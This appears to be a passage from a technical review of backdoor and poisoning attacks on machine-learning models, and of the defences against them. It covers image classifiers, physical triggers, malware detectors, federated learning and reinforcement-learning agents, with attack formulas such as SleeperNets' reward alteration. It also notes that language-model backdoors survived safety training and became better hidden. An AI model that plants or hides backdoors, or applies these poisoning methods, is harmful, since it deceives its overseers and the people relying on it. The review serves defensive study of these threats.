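In tests on CIFAR-10 against three kinds of targeted poisoning, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and cut the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. It deleted 769 to 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. EPIC, a rival method that needs no confirmed examples, deleted around 20,000 images against one of the same attacks.

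Backdoors were harder to stop when the poisoned images kept their correct labels. In this test, the attacker poisoned 10% of the target class. Narcissus computes its trigger with a substitute network, and the three "Wicked" attacks choose which images to poison.

| Attack | Success with no defence | After activation clustering | After SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% |
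| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering worked better than SAGE against Narcissus but had almost no effect on the other three attacks. SAGE weakened all four, but a backdoor that works 27% to 46% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can try more than once.

The method's main practical weakness is that it needs two confirmed poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite an earlier test in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images with altered features and correct labels. A developer might obtain confirmed examples while investigating a known attack, but is unlikely to have any when checking a new dataset. SAGE also relies on the remaining poison resembling the confirmed examples, and Han and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who deliberately varies the poison.

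### Searching a finished model for a trigger

Someone who buys or downloads a model usually has no training data to search. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed a way to look for the trigger in the model itself. For each class $y$, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give the answer $y$ for every image. It describes the patch by a mask $m$, which says how strongly to cover each pixel, and a pattern $\Delta$:

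$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} L\big(f(x'),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term of the sum to be minimised falls as the model labels more images as $y$, and the second penalises large masks. Making a clean model label every image as a stop sign usually takes a large patch. If the model has a backdoor with "stop sign" as its target label, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

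The developer then checks whether any class has an abnormally small patch. Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 9, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 65, 68 and 70 pixels. The median is 60.5, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives the equivalent of a standard deviation, 7.4. The smallest patch is 51.5 pixels below the median, which gives an anomaly index of 51.5/7.4, or about 7. The usual cut-off is 2, so the developer would flag only the first class.

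Testing a model with 1,000 classes requires 1,000 such searches. Lecture notes from Duke University describe a faster version that runs each search partway, then completes only the searches for the most suspicious classes.

The method works best against a small trigger that sends every class to the same target label. It works less well against a tint over the whole image, which does not fit in a small patch. No single patch exposes the BadNets variant whose trigger raises each digit by one, because that trigger produces a different answer for each class. The search can also flag a clean model that has a natural trigger, like the tennis ball in ImageNet.

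### Pruning and fine-tuning

A developer who suspects that a model has a backdoor may prefer to repair the model. Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, deletes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network on clean data. The pruning targets neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues found in BadNets. Fine-tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy and may overwrite what remains of the backdoor. But if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the ordinary task, pruning them also damages the model.

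Fine-tuning alone has given mixed results. It almost erased Souly and colleagues' backdoor in Llama, but in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, backdoors in language models survived several kinds of safety training (reviewed in Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

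Reese and colleagues' work is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. For example, a repair that cuts the success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 94% to 89.3% scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. For clean models the first factor is set at 1, so only lost accuracy counts.

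A snapshot of the results for language models lists seven entries. The best had an average fidelity of 0.52, and the trigger still worked on its repaired models 66% of the time. Another entry reduced the trigger's success rate to 41%, the lowest of the seven, but its models then scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

### Attackers who know the defence

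Each of these methods looks for a side effect of known attacks, such as unusual features, a small patch or neurons that are otherwise inactive. An attacker who knows how a defence works can try to avoid the side effect it looks for, so researchers need to test defences against such adaptive attacks. A good result against other attacks shows only that the defence works when the attacker does not know about it.

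How far an attacker can adapt to a defence depends on what they control. Someone who supplies only data can use a substitute network to disguise the features of poisoned images, as the hidden-trigger attack does, but the disguise may not work on the victim's network. A malicious trainer can train the network to pass a known test, and in theory can hide a backdoor that no efficient test would find. Certified defences also work against adaptive attackers, within their certified limits.

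### A review of 183 defence papers

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined how 183 papers published since 2018 tested backdoor defences. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading conferences on AI and security. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. Around 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet dataset. Most tested visible triggers with wrong labels, and none of the five most popular test attacks was newer than 2021. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Nearly 60% of the defences work on finished models, and fewer than 5% clean the data before training.

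Abad and colleagues then ran 15 of the defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in more than 3,000 experiments. These are some of the averages for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes:

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
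| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 71.6% |
| Meta-Sift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
| AIBD | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.4% | 23.1% | 3.6% |

AIBD stopped most attacks but left the model almost useless, even when there was no attack. NAD, which repairs a finished model, and PDB, which changes the training, gave the best balance of accuracy and protection. Their improvement at higher poison fractions is probably misleading, because the averages for 5% and 20% exclude Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks to stop. Narcissus was excluded because it can poison only the target class, which is 1% of CIFAR-100.

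The poor results for spectral signatures are weaker evidence against the method than they seem, because it assumes that poisoned images are a minority of their class, and these tests broke that assumption. Each class of CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images. If an attacker relabels 1% of the dataset, or 500 images, as a single class, about half of that class is poisoned. At 20%, poisoned images outnumber clean ones by about 20 to 1, so the clean images become the outliers. The tests show that the method fails under these conditions, but not how it would do against a few dozen poisoned images.

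On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift both stopped the attacks and kept the model usable, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. The same defence had reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 12.6%, so developers cannot safely choose a defence based on its results on another dataset. Neural Cleanse and two similar detectors generally found the BadNets backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones.

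The defences also needed a lot of computing time and memory. The successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, three defences failed to finish within ten hours, and some runs on ImageNet used over 300 gigabytes of memory. Abad and colleagues kept each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that some would probably do better with tuning. But a developer who does not know whether there is an attack cannot measure its success rate, and so cannot use that rate to tune a defence.

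### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI began in 2020 and tested detectors on a much larger scale. Its tests were designed for a buyer who receives a finished model and has to decide whether to trust it. The test teams, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models covered images, text, malware, network traffic and reinforcement learning, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

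For the first image models, the test teams pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a coloured polygon as the trigger and changed the label. Later triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some tinted the whole image. The teams also put triggers on other signs and kept the correct labels, to stop a network from learning the polygon as a class of its own.

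Each model was trained from scratch where possible, because fine-tuned copies of one public model have similar parameters, and a detector can compare a suspect copy with the original and look for odd changes. The language models were usually fine-tuned copies, since training them from scratch cost too much.

The research teams received some models to practise on and submitted detection programs, which NIST ran on hidden models. Reese and colleagues compared results across three rounds of image classification, in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. One team's detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the other two rounds. Another team's later detectors did well on both the August and February models and reasonably well on the December ones, so detectors could become more general. But many teams did poorly even on the round they had entered. Some detectors had also overfitted,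 scoring much better on the practice models than on the hidden ones.

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, because detectors flagged ordinary classification errors as backdoors. The test teams tried to limit false alarms by making the models accurate and hard to fool with altered inputs. Models in ordinary use may have more natural weaknesses, so they could cause more false alarms.

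Reese and colleagues conclude that searching for the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Statistical analysis of the parameters was faster and worked best on small models when there were others to compare them with, but it was much less effective on large, complex models. Adapting a detector from images to text took considerable extra work. For large language models, they consider the traditional methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. They also regard complete removal as unsolved, since repairs can weaken a backdoor but the developer cannot be sure that it is gone.

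### False alarms when backdoors are rare

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, but a company that checks models from a public repository would probably find very few. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a much larger share of the company's alarms would then be false.

Take an illustrative case with made-up figures. Of 10,000 models, 10 have backdoors. A detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 backdoored models and 5% of the 9,990 clean ones, which is about 500. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is therefore

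$$\frac{9}{9 + 499.5} \approx 1.8\%$$

If half of the 10,000 models had backdoors, the same detector would flag 4,500 backdoored models and 250 clean ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

TrojAI's later detection score, ROC-AUC, does not reveal this problem because it stays the same however rare backdoors are. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. To judge whether a detector is practical, a developer also needs to know its false-alarm rate at the setting they plan to use. In this example, the rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct.

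If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would reduce the 509 flagged models to about 33, of which 8 would have backdoors. But two detectors may well make the same mistakes, because both can flag a clean model that has a natural trigger. The developer could try the recovered trigger on new images, but a natural trigger would also work on them. Finding poisoned examples in the training data would confirm that a backdoor was planted, but a buyer who has only the finished model cannot look for them.

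## Trials with physical objects, malware detectors and shared training

A trigger added by computer looks the same every time, but a physical one, such as a pair of sunglasses, looks different in each photograph depending on the light and the angle of the head. Some researchers have therefore tested physical triggers. Others have tested attacks in which the attacker cannot control the labels, or can corrupt only a limited number of the devices that train a shared model.

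### Objects worn on the face

Gu and colleagues had photographed a single stop sign with a Post-it note on it. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a much larger test on face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without one of seven objects. The attacker adds photographs of people wearing one of the objects to the training data, all labelled as the target person. The victim then uses the poisoned data to retrain the last two layers of a network already trained on faces.

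With a poison fraction of 25%, the attack success rates on three networks were:

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

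An unpoisoned network scores 10% on this measure, presumably because one volunteer in ten is the target. Clean accuracy stayed at 98% or more on VGG16 for every object except the earrings. On the other two networks, the dots and tattoos lowered it from about 100% to between 90% and 93%, which a developer might notice. The earrings' 85% on DenseNet is less impressive because clean accuracy there fell to 63%.

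Earrings made a poor trigger because of where people wear them, not because of their size, since tattoos of about the same size worked well. Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph most influenced the network's answer and found that it relied on facial features, even after training on the earrings. They then digitally moved the objects. Earrings worked 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it, while sunglasses dropped from 99% to 81% when moved off the face. An attacker therefore needs an object that sits in a part of the image the network already relies on.

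An attacker can make the poison without photographing anyone. Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses or a bandana into the training photographs by computer, and the real objects later activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones did. Blurring, compression and noise in the test photographs did little to stop either object from activating it.

An attacker may be able to add data for only some of the people a system recognises. To test this, Wenger and colleagues mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures and chose one of the figures as the target. The sunglasses, bandana and tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, the dots 85% and the tape 68%.

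These experiments do not show whether a stranger could pass as the target by wearing the same sunglasses, which matters for security, because the people who wore the object in the test photographs had also worn it in the training photographs.

The attacker must also control a large share of the training data, between 15% and 25%. With about 43 clean training photographs per person, the attacker reaches 25% by adding about 143 poisoned photographs, all under the target's name. Roughly three quarters of the photographs under that name would then be poisoned, and most of the poisoned ones would show somebody else.

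This imbalance also matters for the tests of defences. Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the models with dots as the trigger, 10% of those with sunglasses and none of those with a bandana or tattoo. Spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, but removing those before retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Wenger and colleagues blame such failures on physical triggers, which activate many of the same neurons as ordinary photographs. But spectral signatures and activation clustering are not designed for a class that is mostly poisoned, so both might do better against an attacker who poisons a smaller share of it.

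Defenders can also try to identify the physical object that triggers a backdoor. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025; first presented in 2021) describes a method for identifying triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat in a compromised network. The correct object was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

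### Triggers that already appear in photographs

Staging photographs is laborious, so Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched public image collections for objects that could already serve as triggers. They built a graph of objects in which the weight of each link is the number of images that contain both objects. A good trigger has strong links to many classes. They then kept only classes that rarely appear together, so the network would not associate some other object with the target label.

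Jeans, wheels and chairs qualified as possible triggers in Open Images, as did doormats and chain-link fences in ImageNet. These images are harmless unless someone relabels them to create a backdoor, for example by labeling every motorcycle or umbrella pictured with jeans as a guitar.

With 20% of the training data relabelled in this way, the triggers in Open Images worked 68% of the time, and clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. The attack was much weaker than with staged photographs. The attacker does not have to take pictures but needs control over the labels, which an annotation contractor might have. Wenger and colleagues excluded people and body parts, which could set off the backdoor by accident, but they did not exclude jeans, which are also common.

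Some models have usable triggers even though nobody relabelled their training data. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, which nobody had planted. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones. Natural backdoors take less effort to exploit because the attacker needs no access to the training data, but the attacker can use only the triggers and wrong answers the model already has. Poisoning is worth the extra effort only if the attacker needs a particular trigger or answer.

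### Traffic cones on the road

A self-driving car uses lane detection to find the edges of its lane. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed that a dishonest data vendor or annotation company could poison the training images. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones close together in the next lane, one upright and one lying down. They pasted the cones into 20 to 100 of 3,626 training images and redrew the lane boundary so that it led into the next lane.

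A lane detector outputs lines rather than a class, so Han and colleagues measured error as the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lines. On 50 test images with cones, the average error was 18.5 to 25.7 degrees for four types of backdoored detector and 0.8 to 3.1 degrees for clean detectors. Raising the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100 increased the error by at most five degrees.

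A second version of the attack works even if someone checks the annotations. Training software usually shrinks images to a standard size, and an attacker can alter an image so that it shows a different scene when shrunk. In this case, an ordinary right-hand bend with correct lane lines became a left-hand bend with two cones, but the annotations still had the lines for the right-hand bend. This produced errors of 21 to 35 degrees. The attacker has to know how the software shrinks images, but most of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined used one of two common methods. A developer could catch the attack by looking at the shrunken images.

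Han and colleagues also placed real cones in front of two vehicles, a small unmanned one and a Baidu Apollo car. In one run, the small vehicle treated a right turn as a left turn and hit roadside trees. They present these runs as individual examples, which are good evidence that the attack can work on a real road but don't show how often it does.

Backdoor attacks on lane detectors may not be reliable on real roads. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier attacks have limited effect when the viewpoint, weather or light changes. The paper introduces a trigger that has no fixed shape and resembles mud on the road or the camera lens, and reports an average attack success rate 25.15% higher than other methods. Mud is easy for an attacker to supply, but it is also more likely than a special arrangement of traffic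 cones to appear by chance.

### Malware detectors that learn from submitted files

Security companies train malware detectors partly on files submitted by the public. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, asked whether an attacker could exploit this without controlling the labels. The platforms that collect the files label each one using the verdicts of several antivirus engines. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain a hidden pattern. The engines correctly label them harmless, and a detector trained on them can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless program. The attacker later adds the same pattern to malware so that the detector will classify it as harmless.

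The detectors in these experiments classify a file without running it, using a list of features such as its size and how many sections it has. The main dataset, EMBER, gives 2,351 features for each of 600,000 training files, half of them malicious. A trigger is a set of particular values for a few of these features.

To choose the features, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes the model's verdict towards "malware" or "harmless". They took the features with the largest total effect in either direction. For the values, one option is to use the rarest ones. Another is to pick the value $v$ that minimises

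$$\frac{1}{c_v} + \sum |S_v|$$

where $c_v$ is the number of files with that value and the sum adds up the sizes of its SHAP scores. The first term is small for common values, and the second is small for values that barely affect the verdict. The poison then has little contrary evidence to overcome.

A stealthier strategy builds the trigger one feature at a time. The attacker picks a value for one feature that is common in harmless files, discards every file without it, and repeats this with the remaining files. The final combination of values occurs naturally in harmless files, so it does not stand out.

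If the attacker can set any feature, the attack is very effective. With 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and a trigger of eight features, a detector based on decision trees recognised less than 3% of the triggered malware that it would otherwise have caught. With 1,500 poisoned files, it recognised less than half. Its accuracy on other files hardly changed. Against a neural network, the attack needed a larger trigger, of 32 features, to reduce the detection rate to 5%.

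In practice, an attacker cannot set most of the features. Many are scrambled summaries of the file's contents, which are extremely hard to control by editing the file, and others change whenever a related feature does. Severi and colleagues could reliably edit only 17. With those 17 and 1% poison, an attacker who could only query the tree-based detector reduced its detection rate to 44.6%. An attacker who had to design the trigger on a different model reduced it to 54.5%. The weakest attacker tested, who also had only a fifth of the training data and used the stealthier trigger, reduced detection by about 11 percentage points with 1% poison and 40 with 4%.

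Editing a program can break it. Every harmless file that Severi and colleagues managed to mark kept its harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the marked malware still worked. This breakage is a minor obstacle, since an attacker needs only a small share of the available files and can write new ones to suit the trigger. The attack also cut detection to 21% for PDFs when 1.5% of the training data was poisoned, and to 43% for Android apps when 2% was.

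This table shows the effect of a filter called isolation forest, which removes unusual files, on attacks with 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 editable features:

| Detector | Trigger | Triggered malware detected | Poisoned files removed | Detected after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Rare values | 59.4% | 6,000 | 99.2% |
| Decision trees | Stealthier combination | 83.2% | 204 | 83.7% |
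| Neural network | Rare values | 41.0% | 6,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network | Stealthier combination | 84.6% | 175 | 80.3% |

The filter removed all the poison from the stronger attacks, along with more than 11,000 harmless files each time. It worked only because the defender limited the search to the 32 most influential features. On the full set, it found about 1% of the poison. The stealthier poison got past the filter, but the detectors still caught at least 80% of the malware that carried its trigger.

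Commercial detectors train on tens or hundreds of millions of files, according to Severi and colleagues, so an attacker would have to submit at least 100,000 files to poison 1% of the data. Far fewer might be enough if the number of poisoned files matters more than their share, as it does for simple backdoors in language models. These experiments did not test that, because they did not vary the amount of clean data.

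A later attack, *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), uses a selective backdoor meant to hide only the attacker's own malware. This is a more realistic goal, because criminals gain nothing by hiding a competitor's.

### Training shared among many devices

In federated learning, participants train a model together without handing over their data. The server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to $n$ selected devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns an update $u_k$, the change it made to the parameters. The server then adds the average update, multiplied by a step size $\eta$:

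$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k$$

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses this method to predict the next word a person will type. Because the text stays on the phone, Google cannot check it for poisoned data.

A single participant can backdoor the shared model because someone who controls a device can send any numbers they like as its update. Suppose the server averages 100 updates with a step size of 1. The attacker trains a backdoored copy of the model, multiplies its difference from the current model by 100 and sends the result. Averaging divides it by 100, so the whole change goes into the shared model. This is called model poisoning. An attacker who can alter only the data on the device has much less influence, because the app's own software computes the update.

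*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) simulates a word-prediction system with 83,293 participants, who are Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each. The attacker wants the model to suggest a chosen last word when anyone types a certain sentence, for example to make a brand look good. To train this behaviour, the attacker replaces the end of each passage of ordinary text with the sentence and calculates the loss only on the sentence's last word. The varied text before the sentence helps the backdoor work in different contexts. The attacker does not have to tamper with any input later, because ordinary users type the trigger themselves.

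Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, replied that research on federated learning assumes attackers control far too many devices. Leading attack papers assume that up to 25% are compromised, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the plausible maximum at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who alters training data and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices to alter model updates. For Gboard, those limits are still a million and 100,000 phones, respectively.

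At the researchers' price of about $25 per device, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, not counting the engineers needed to keep the attack running. The researchers add that someone with that much access could use it for bank fraud or ransomware instead. The limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not measurements, and two of the four researchers worked at Google.

They tested only attacks that lower accuracy in general. With plain averaging and no defence, they report these accuracies:

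| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(Their detailed analysis gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.)

In one simple defence, the server shrinks any update longer than a set limit down to that limit, so an attacker cannot multiply a change by 100. With this defence, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point at these shares of compromised devices. Capping how much data each device may contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

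The results for plain averaging are less reassuring. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain them by the small number of devices selected in each round, which was 25 to 50 in their simulations. If a share $M$ of devices is compromised, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-M)^n$$

For $M = 0.01\%$ and 50 devices, the chance of selecting at least one compromised device in a round is 0.5%. But they say that real systems may select up to 5,000 devices per round, which raises the chance to 39%. With plain averaging, one compromised device is enough to ruin the model. They also report the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so a model that did well before being ruined would still score well. A real service would have to notice the damage and return to the earlier version.

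None of this establishes how dangerous backdoors are in federated learning, because an attack that lowers accuracy by less than one point could still have planted a backdoor.

### Poisoned data that imitate malicious updates

The low limits for data poisoning depend partly on its being weaker than model poisoning. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, showed that the difference can be small if the attacker knows enough. At each training step, their attacker first works out a harmful gradient. In the most successful version, this is the average honest gradient $g$ minus a multiple $z$ of its usual variation $\sigma$, which keeps it close enough to honest gradients to look normal. The attacker then searches for images $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ that would produce nearly the same gradient:

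$$\min_{x_i,\,y_i}\; \Big\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) - (g - z\sigma)\Big\|^2$$

where $m$ is the number of poisoned images in the step.

On CIFAR-10, a poison fraction of 1% made training break down in three of four runs with ordinary gradient descent. With Adam, a common alternative that rescales each step, the same attack only delayed the network's best accuracy from the fourth pass through the data to the sixth and lowered it from 67.1% to 66.3%.

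In the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, the attacker has to see the current parameters and insert new poison at every step. Shejwalkar and colleagues had dismissed this combination as impractical, because anyone who can read the model on a device during training can usually send a false update directly. Bouaziz and colleagues show that accepting data instead of updates does not by itself rule out severe damage. They did not test an attacker who has to prepare all the poison in advance, as someone who posts images online usually does.

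### Realistic conditions and remaining assumptions

The trials were most realistic about how an attacker presents the trigger to the deployed model, the fifth condition for an attack. Cameras photographed real sunglasses and cones. Malware authors write the files the detector examines, so they can add a trigger as long as the program still works. Severi and colleagues also realistically assumed that antivirus engines, not the attacker, would supply the labels. In the face and lane experiments, the attacker could choose the labels, except in the version that exploited image shrinking.

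Like the laboratory experiments, these trials largely assumed the first two conditions, that an attacker could get poison into the training data and past the filters. Severi and colleagues came closest to testing them by checking that two antivirus products still classified their marked programs as harmless, but they did not follow any file from a public feed into a commercial detector. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated how much access an attacker could plausibly obtain, but only for federated learning.

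## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error instead of from a labelled dataset, so an attacker cannot plant a backdoor just by relabelling pictures. Most researchers who attack such agents alter the agent's recorded observations, actions and rewards.

### How an agent learns

At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the screen of a video game or the readings of a car's sensors. Its policy, usually a neural network, chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a positive reward for getting closer to its destination and a negative one for a collision.

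Training adjusts the policy to make the return, the discounted sum of all later rewards, as large as possible:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts as 0.37. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. If an action $a$ earns a reward $r$ and leads to the state $s'$, its value is

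$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

The value of an agent's action depends on both its immediate reward and what follows, so a reward that an attacker adds at one step also raises the value of the steps that led to it. This can change how the agent behaves when no trigger is present. In an image classifier's training data, by contrast, a wrong label on one picture does not change the correct label of another.

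### Altered screens and fixed bonuses

TrojDRL, by Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2020), was among the first backdoor attacks on agents that use deep networks. The attacker intercepts the data passing between an Atari game and the agent. On a small share of steps, the attacker adds a patch to the screen image and replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it takes any other. In a stronger version, the attacker also forces the agent to take the target action on some of those steps.

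Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, repeated the attack without forced actions. Their trigger was a small checkerboard at the top of the screen, and the target action was "move right". After they altered 0.03% of steps, the agent moved right when the trigger appeared 99.8% of the time in Breakout and 98.4% in Q*bert.

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) later reported very different success rates for TrojDRL, 27% in Breakout and 33% in Q*bert. Breakout has only four actions, so an agent choosing at random would pick the target action 25% of the time. The two teams measured success differently and probably also trained their agents differently, but the gap shows that a success rate for one game is weak evidence of how reliable an attack is in general.

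### Why a fixed bonus can fail

Suppose the trigger appears and the agent has two choices. The target action leads to future reward worth 10, after discounting, and the other action leads to future reward worth 15. The attacker pays +1 for the target action and −1 for the other. The totals are

$$Q(\text{target}) = 1 + 10 = 11, \qquad Q(\text{other}) = -1 + 15 = 14$$

The agent learns to take the other action because the bonus and penalty together are worth 2, while the difference in future reward is worth 5.

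A bonus and penalty of more than 2.5 would work here, but the attacker would need more than 25 in a state where the futures differed in value by 50. The attacker could use a very large bonus in every state, but that can spoil the agent's normal behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues prove this with a small example where the agent can reach its goal by a short or a long route. The long route's extra steps give the agent more chances to meet the trigger and collect the bonus. If the bonus equals the reward for reaching the goal and the attacker alters a share $\beta$ of the steps, the agent learns to take the long route whenever $\gamma > 1-\beta$. With 0.5% of steps altered, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.995. A larger bonus would cause the same problem at a lower $\gamma$.

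### Cancelling the future

SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose, subtracts the future from the reward. When the agent takes action $a$ in a triggered state and moves to $s'$, the attacker sets the reward to

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^{+}] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $a^{+}$ is the target action and $\mathbb{1}[a = a^{+}]$ is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise. In the example, the target action now earns 1 − 10 = −9 and the other earns 0 − 15 = −15. Adding the future rewards of 10 and 15 gives totals of 1 and 0, so the agent learns to take the target action. The result would be the same if the futures differed by 50 or 5,000.

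A triggered state is now worth at most 1, whatever it was worth before, which would distort the value of the steps leading to it. The attacker therefore also corrects the reward $r$ of the step just before the trigger. If $\tilde{s}$ is the triggered state and $s$ the same state without the trigger, the corrected reward is

$$r - \gamma V(\tilde{s}) + \gamma V(s)$$

The earlier step then has the same value as if the trigger had never appeared.

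Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal under these altered rewards only if it always takes the target action in triggered states and is optimal for the original task in all other states. The proof assumes that triggered observations never occur naturally and that the attacker knows every value $V$ exactly. It also covers only optimal policies, and training a deep network may not find one.

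In practice, the attacker estimates $V$ by adding up the discounted rewards that followed in the same episode (one complete game or journey). The attacker can also scale the bonus and the subtracted future value up or down. Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, and compared it with TrojDRL and BadRL. BadRL uses a second network to find the states in which the target action would do the most harm. To make the three attacks more comparable, the researchers removed forced actions from TrojDRL and used a hand-made trigger for BadRL.

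| Environment | Steps altered, at most | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Highway Merge (simulated driving) | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Trade BTC (bitcoin trading) | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |

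Without the trigger, SleeperNets agents earned at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return. TrojDRL agents earned only 26.6% in Car Racing, so anyone watching the training would have noticed a problem.

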